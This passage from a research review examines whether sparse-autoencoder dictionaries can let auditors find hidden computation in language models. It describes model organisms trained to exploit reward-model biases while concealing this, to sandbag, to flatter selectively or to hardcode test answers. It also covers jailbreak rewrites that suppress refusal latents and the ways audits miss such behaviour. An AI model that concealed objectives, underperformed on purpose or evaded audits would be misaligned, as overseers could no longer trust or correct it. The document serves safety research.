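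This is preliminary work on one grammatical pattern in one small model, but it shows how an inventory can contain the right latent and omit what produces it. An auditor could read a correct label for "plural subject" but could not explain how the model identified the subject as plural. If a latent for a harmful plan depended on the error in the same way, the auditor could see when it was active but not trace what triggered it.

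### Information about training data and prompts

Google DeepMind's probes for harmful intent did worse on unfamiliar prompts when they were given only the SAE's copy of the activations, which suggested that the error contains useful information. In 2026, *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* reported a clearer case. It examined whether activations reveal that a particular document was in a model's fine-tuning data, which matters for privacy. The paper describes training one set of detectors on the SAE's copies of the activations and another on the errors.

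In experiments on Pythia models, SAE reconstructions made fine-tuning documents harder to detect, and the reconstruction error contained much of the lost evidence. Detectors did better with the error than with the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six model families. Simple differences between the documents, such as their length or the words they contained, didn't account for the pattern.

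A privacy tool that edits only the latents could therefore leave the evidence of memorisation in place. Finding this evidence in the error fits Olah's expectation that models have very many features for memorised text, most of them too rare for a dictionary to learn. It doesn't prove that such features exist, because a detector can pick up faint statistical traces that don't correspond to anything the model represents as a unit. It also doesn't show that the model uses what the detector finds.

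Probe results also depend on how the probes are trained. In the same project as the grammar experiment, one researcher trained linear probes to tell whether a statement was true and which of two people had made it. At first, probes on the error did better than probes on the full activation, which suggested that the dictionary had concentrated the relevant information in its error. With a better training method, probes on the full activation did best, so the first result probably reflected poorly chosen training settings. An advantage for the error over the copy is more meaningful than one over the full activation, because the full activation contains everything in both.

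Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that behaviour suppressed through SAE latents can return, mainly through the reconstruction error.

### Whether a smaller error makes behaviour easier to explain

If behaviour depends on the error, a dictionary with less of it might give better explanations. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested one version of this idea by asking whether someone who understands the effect of each latent separately can predict the effect of changing several together.

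For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents and removed different subsets of them, leaving everything else in the activation unchanged, including the error. They measured the effect on a behaviour such as choosing the correct verb, then fitted a model that predicts the effect of each subset by adding up a separate contribution from each latent. SAR₁ is the share of the variation that this sum does not explain, so a value of 0.05 means that the sum explains 95% of it.

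Across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the rankings of subsets predicted by sums had an average correlation of 0.978 with the real rankings, and allowing for interactions between pairs of latents raised this to 0.996. SAE latents also gave simpler explanations than random combinations of the same directions in all 18 cases. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median SAR₁ was 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the random combinations. This suggests that dictionary latents are better units than an arbitrary division of the same activity.

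However, dictionaries with smaller reconstruction errors didn't reliably have more predictable effects. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B on three behaviours. They counted how often the sum gave the wrong direction for an effect, for example by predicting that removing certain latents would make the right verb more likely when removing them actually made it less likely. The table shows how these mistakes correlated with the unexplained variance on each prompt and with SAR₁.

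| Behaviour | Correlation with unexplained variance | Correlation with SAR₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Simple copying | −0.08 | 0.27 |
| Subject–verb agreement | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| Identifying the indirect object | −0.01 | 0.40 |

The correlations in the first column are close to zero, but they would be clearly positive if a smaller error made the latents' effects easier to predict. SAR₁ has an advantage in this comparison because Ma and colleagues calculate both it and the mistakes from the same predictions, but that doesn't explain why the unexplained variance fails to predict the mistakes. The experiment also doesn't test what the error contributes to behaviour, because the error stayed fixed throughout.

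Adding up individual effects predicted the combined effect much less well when researchers pushed the model in new directions instead of removing existing activity. Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering directions from SAE latents in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the effect on 1,400 exam questions. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was only 0.59, or 0.78 when the prediction also included the effects of pairs. Even with pairs, about 39% of the variation was unexplained, so knowing what each of these 16 directions does alone would leave much of their combined effect unexplained.

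## Tests that would tell the readings apart

The results so far fit more than one account of the remainder. Five tests could help distinguish between them, and researchers have done parts of each test.

The table compares the predictions of three readings of the remainder: hidden computation, bookkeeping, and artefacts of the SAE and its labels. It leaves out the view that safety work doesn't need a complete inventory, because that view doesn't predict what the remainder contains.

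| Test | Hidden computation | Bookkeeping | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove labelled latents, unlabelled latents and error separately | Removing unlabelled latents or error changes safety-relevant behaviour more than the rise in loss would suggest | Removing unlabelled latents raises loss on all kinds of text, with no special effect on safety-relevant behaviour | The effect of removing unlabelled latents changes a lot from one SAE to another |
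| Plant an objective and look for it | It appears mainly in unlabelled latents or the error | It appears mainly in labelled latents | It appears in different combinations of latents in different SAEs |
| Retrain the SAE from other random seeds | Unlabelled latents recur about as often as labelled ones of the same frequency | Unlabelled latents cover the same subspace each time, even if individual latents change | Unlabelled latents recur much less often than labelled ones |
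| Label latents by their effects | Some unlabelled latents have a specific effect on behaviour such as refusal or deception | Effects are general, such as making the model less confident | Effects are weak, inconsistent or the same as those of labelled latents |
| Inspect a random sample | Some unlabelled latents turn out to be dangerous | Most turn out to track something routine | Most turn out to be fragments or mixtures, or to have a pattern that the labelling model missed |

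Each reading could be right about some latents and wrong about others, so mixed results are likely.

### Removing each part of the activity

Researchers could replace the labelled latents, the unlabelled latents and the reconstruction error with their average values, one part at a time. For each part, they would measure the rise in loss on ordinary text, $\Delta L$, and the change in a safety-relevant behaviour, $\Delta B$, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The ratio $\Delta B/\Delta L$ is more informative than either number alone, because removing a large part of the activity will damage almost everything the model does.

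Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the labelled latents raises the loss by 2 and lowers the refusal rate by 60 percentage points, while removing the unlabelled latents raises the loss by 0.1 and lowers the refusal rate by 30 points. Per unit of added loss, removing the unlabelled latents lowers the refusal rate ten times as much. This would show that safety-relevant behaviour depends on latents nobody understands, though not that any of them is dangerous.

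The error-removal experiments on grammar and general loss cover only part of this test. Some circuit studies leave the error in place by design. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserts Gemma Scope dictionaries after all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, calculates the error on the original prompt and then holds it fixed. Holding the error fixed is useful for comparing latents, but the experiment therefore can't show what the error contributes.

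There is some evidence about the labelled latents for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) selected latents associated with refusal and summed their contributions. The similarity between these sums and the refusal directions found in the full activations was typically 0.85 to 0.97. Steering with a few of these latents also changed refusal in the same way as steering with the original direction, while random latents had much weaker effects. The dictionary therefore seems to capture most of what this direction does. But if the figures are cosine similarities, they leave 6% to 28% of the direction's squared length unexplained, and only an experiment that removes this remainder would show whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

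Even a complete version of this test would cover only the prompts that researchers try. Removing a latent that is inactive on all of them changes nothing, so the test can't rule out that some rare input would activate it.

### Planting an objective

Researchers can train a hidden objective into a model so that they know what an audit should find. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which scores responses and has biases that a chat model can exploit. Marks's team trained a model to exploit these biases while concealing that it did so, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026).

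Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes AI agents that later played the same game. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. The team also developed the agents on this game, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

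These results show that interpretability can help find an objective, but not which part of a dictionary the objective appears in. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) partly answer that question in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing 52 reward-model biases, then trained it to exploit some of them and to resist questions about its objective. The model also exploited biases held out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits. Attempts to make it reveal the objective through unusual prompts failed.

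The team then looked at the 20 SAE latents that were most active on the token marking the start of the assistant's turn. One was active when the model exploited quite different biases, for example by giving a country's population in brackets, using unnecessary decimal places or recommending films. It was also active on the documents that described the biases. But in the original Llama model, the same latent responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms and some text about machine learning.

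A label based on ordinary text would probably have described this latent as related to technical writing. This part of the objective therefore appeared in a latent whose label could have looked harmless, rather than in an obviously unlabelled latent or in the error. That result doesn't fit any of the three predictions neatly, but it is closest to the artefact reading, because the problem is a latent that mixes several things and a label that covers only some of them.

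The result is also incomplete. The SAE came from the original model, so it had no latent for any direction the new training may have created, and the team didn't examine the SAE's error. They also didn't run a blind audit, and they say they are unsure whether finding this latent would have led an auditor to the objective. The interpretability audit in the original game had an advantage because its SAE had been trained on the documents about the biases.

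The 43 latents in *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, which studied the replicated model, pose a similar problem for labels. One responds to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to replies that praise the question before avoiding it. Neither description would alarm an auditor. But the study ran prepared responses through the model, so some of these latents may reflect only differences in wording. It also didn't test whether any of them cause concealment.

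### Audits of many planted behaviours

*AuditBench* is a broader test. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run.

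With only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Overall, SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. They helped with one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, raising successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. The SAE showed latents about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes.

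In another case, the investigator failed to use relevant evidence from the SAE. The model cheated on coding tests by hardcoding the answers, and the SAE showed latents about the format of competitive programming problems. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never checked for hardcoded answers.

*AuditBench* can't show whether unlabelled latents contain the planted behaviours, because its SAE tool filters out the activity that the hidden-computation reading is about. The tool lists the 50 most active latents on each token of 50 general prompts, and a language model discards tokens where the latents don't share a theme. Sheshadri and colleagues regard these tokens as probably noise, and discarding them makes the tool easier to use.

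General prompts may also miss behaviour that needs a trigger. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that looked inside the model helped find this. A tool that made the model write the *user's* side of a conversation succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

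The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, in which one team trained models to underperform on tests and another tried to identify them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, report that the auditors classified only one of five models correctly in the first phase, and two of five when they could also train the models. The researchers tried SAEs only afterwards, when they already knew which models had been trained to underperform. They thought SAEs showed promise but found no strong evidence that the auditors would have won by using SAEs.

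### Why a planted objective may be unrepresentative

An objective that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's representations, whereas a problem that emerges by itself might be more diffuse. They also trained some of their models on 40,000 documents about a single behaviour. If an SAE were trained on the same documents, the behaviour would be common enough to get its own latent, but an objective that nobody planted might not correspond to any particular set of documents.

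A naturally occurring objective could also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues note that training a model directly to underperform removes the chance to catch it planning this in its written reasoning. A model that developed the same strategy by accident might reveal the plan in that reasoning, or it might resist detection more cleverly. The success rates from these games therefore can't be used as estimates, or even as upper or lower limits, for naturally occurring objectives.

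In a stronger experiment, researchers could plant the same objective by several methods, then replace the labelled latents, the unlabelled latents and the reconstruction error one at a time to see which replacement stops the behaviour. Repeating this with an SAE trained on the altered model would show whether activity fell into the error only because the original SAE had no latent for it.

### Checking whether unlabelled latents recur

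If an unlabelled latent is an accident of one training run, an SAE trained from another random seed will probably not contain it. Existing seed comparisons support this for some latents, although those that don't recur still cover much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents were 4.5 times as likely to have a perfect label score in their tests. GPT-5 predicted with 88% accuracy whether a latent was stable from its label alone.

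The link between recurrence and meaning also appears outside language models. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structures. Among the latents that best matched known biological concepts, it found a correlation of 0.51 between how well a latent matched and how reliably it recurred. In a wider group, the more stable latents were about twice as likely to match a known concept.

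These studies mostly start from recurrence and test whether stable latents are easier to understand. For this test, researchers would instead separate labelled and unlabelled latents first, then compare how often each group recurs. They would have to use dictionaries of the same size, because match rates may depend on size. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found that 93.3% of latents matched across seeds in a dictionary with only 15 latents, compared with about 30% in some large dictionaries.

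Tests also need to control for how often latents are active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that frequent and clear features tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Suppose a model has many real but rare features and each dictionary has room for one in twenty of them, chosen roughly at random. A latent for one of these features would recur in about 5% of other dictionaries, so Gerasimov and colleagues would count it as unstable even though the feature is real.

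A rare latent's failure to recur is therefore weak evidence that it is an artefact. Recurrence is better evidence that a latent reflects something in the model, but it doesn't show whether the latent reflects a position signal or part of a harmful plan.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several SAEs, initialised a new SAE with the most stable ones, and trained it briefly. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. If researchers tried to label the latents in such an SAE and failed on far fewer than in an ordinary one, that would support the artefact reading. They would still need to check that the SAE hadn't lost rare features, because losing them would barely lower the explained variance.

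### Labelling latents by their effects

Most labels describe the text that activates a latent. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of describing a latent's effect on the output instead. The first multiplies the latent's direction by the model's unembedding matrix to list the tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses. The second sets the latent to a high value on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then writes a label from each list.

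To check these labels, the team steered the model with the labelled latent and with two others, then asked a judge which of the three sets of text fitted the label. Labels based on activating text generally did worse on this test than labels based on the latent's effects, but were better for predicting which text activates the latent. Combining both kinds of information usually gave the best results.

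Combining the two kinds of label can also reveal a meaning that neither has alone. One feature is active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and strengthening it makes the model write about war. Together, these suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". For 100 latents from Gemma Scope, the two kinds of label were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%. In the rest, the effect was either broader than the activating text suggested or added a different aspect. But the team included only labels that had passed both tests, so these percentages don't describe unlabelled latents.

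Labels based on a latent's effects can also help with latents that never activate in a sample of text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such latents from Gemma 2 2B and used their effects to write prompts that might activate them. This worked for 62% of the residual stream latents but only 9.1% of the MLP latents. Most successful prompts were a start marker and a single token, so activating a latent this way doesn't show that it does anything useful in normal text.

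Paulo and colleagues explain why a latent's effects may sometimes be easier to describe than its inputs. A labelling model that works from inputs has to predict the result of all the computation before the latent, which may be very complicated in a capable model. If the latent has a simple effect on the output, the labelling model only has to identify that effect. Labelling by effects could help with internal variables like Smith's hypothetical loop counter, unless their effects also pass through complicated later steps. It would help less with position latents, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues rely on lists of tokens and many position signals have no natural expression in words.

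Testing the effects of every latent takes a lot of compute, so researchers may want to begin with the influential ones. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) proposes a method for finding the latents with the most causal influence on a given output. Researchers still have to choose the output, and they can't use the method to rank latents by their effect on behaviour they haven't got the model to produce.

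### Safety latents that ordinary inspection can miss

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked for latents that help a model refuse harmful requests but that some jailbreaks suppress. About 99% of latents are inactive on any given prompt, and most tools ignore the inactive ones. They argue that some are inactive only because other latents suppress them. They used transcoders for the MLP layers of five models.

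One experiment on Gemma 2 2B tested 50 candidate latents that were more active on harmful requests the model refused than on harmless ones. Each candidate was switched off on refused prompts where it was active. For 47 of the 50, this made the model comply with at least one request it had refused, and each of the 47 changed at least 20% of the refusals tested. This shows that these latents matter when they are active, but the experiment didn't directly test latents on prompts where they are inactive.

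Swain and Dutta rewrote refused requests until three chat models complied, and many of the models' safety latents became less active, in one case by 80%. They also strengthened the latents that suppress a safety latent, without changing the prompt. At eight times the normal strength, the safety latent's activity fell by 42% on average and 29% of refusals turned into compliance, compared with 5% when they strengthened random latents.

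Results for Gemma 2 2B were less consistent. Of ten safety latents in a follow-up test, only three became less active on the rewritten prompts. Another three had an average activation of zero on the original refused prompts, although switching them off had changed 58% to 82% of refusals in the earlier test. Swain and Dutta suggest that some latents activate while the model writes its answer, not while it reads the prompt. An auditor who labelled those latents from prompts alone could miss what they do.

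This is good evidence for labelling by effect, but only weak evidence for the hidden-computation reading. Swain and Dutta didn't select latents for having bad labels, and the latents they found help the model refuse. Their search also began with the 2,301 of the dictionary's 425,984 latents that were active on about 86,000 prompts. A latent for a trigger that those prompts didn't contain would never have become a candidate. They add that the transcoders' reconstruction error can hide relevant features.

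### Inspecting a random sample

When there are too many unlabelled latents to study one by one, auditors could examine a random sample. Suppose, as an illustration, that a dictionary has $N = 3{,}000$ unlabelled latents, that auditors examine $n = 300$, and that none is dangerous. If $D$ of the 3,000 were dangerous, the chance that the sample missed all of them would be approximately

$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^D = 0.9^D$$

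This falls below 5% when $D$ reaches 29, so the auditors can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the 3,000 unlabelled latents are dangerous. That could still be about 30 latents, and even one is too many for enumerative safety.

Ruling out a single dangerous latent takes far more work. A random sample of $n$ out of $N$ latents has an $n/N$ chance of including it, so a 95% chance requires examining 2,850 of the 3,000. Sampling therefore saves a lot of effort in estimating roughly how common something is, but almost none in checking whether it exists at all.

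Both calculations assume that the auditors always recognise a dangerous latent when they see one. If they recognise each with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance of finding none becomes approximately

$$\left(1 - r\,\frac{n}{N}\right)^D$$

If auditors recognise only half of the dangerous latents they examine ($r = 0.5$), a clean sample of 300 is compatible with up to about 58 dangerous latents instead of 28. With $r = 0.2$, the limit is about 148, or 5% of the total. The problem is worse for a single dangerous latent, which auditors catch with probability $rn/N$. With $r = 0.5$, they have only a 50% chance of catching it even if they examine all 3,000 latents.

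Nobody knows the right value of $r$, and there is reason to doubt that it is close to 1. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, human experts with a full set of tools scored worse than automated labellers at explaining latents. Explaining when a latent is active isn't the same as recognising danger, but the result suggests that careful human review is not a reliable check. The latent for exploiting reward-model biases could easily have been mistaken for one for technical text, and *AuditBench*'s investigator missed hardcoded answers even when it could see relevant latents.

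Auditors could estimate $r$, the chance that they recognise a dangerous latent when they examine it, by adding latents with known dangerous effects to the sample and counting how many they catch. The estimate would be useful only if unknown dangerous latents were about as easy to recognise as the added ones. If every dangerous latent looked harmless for the same reason, $r$ would be zero, and finding none in the sample would put no upper limit on the number in the dictionary.

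Sampling unlabelled latents also leaves out labelled latents whose labels are misleading, and it doesn't cover the reconstruction error. A feature with no latent can't appear in the sample, however many latents the auditors examine. They could instead sample tokens and study the error on each. But if a feature's trigger occurs once in a billion tokens, they would need about 3 billion tokens for a 95% chance of including it at least once, and they would then have to recognise the feature in an error vector that has no label.
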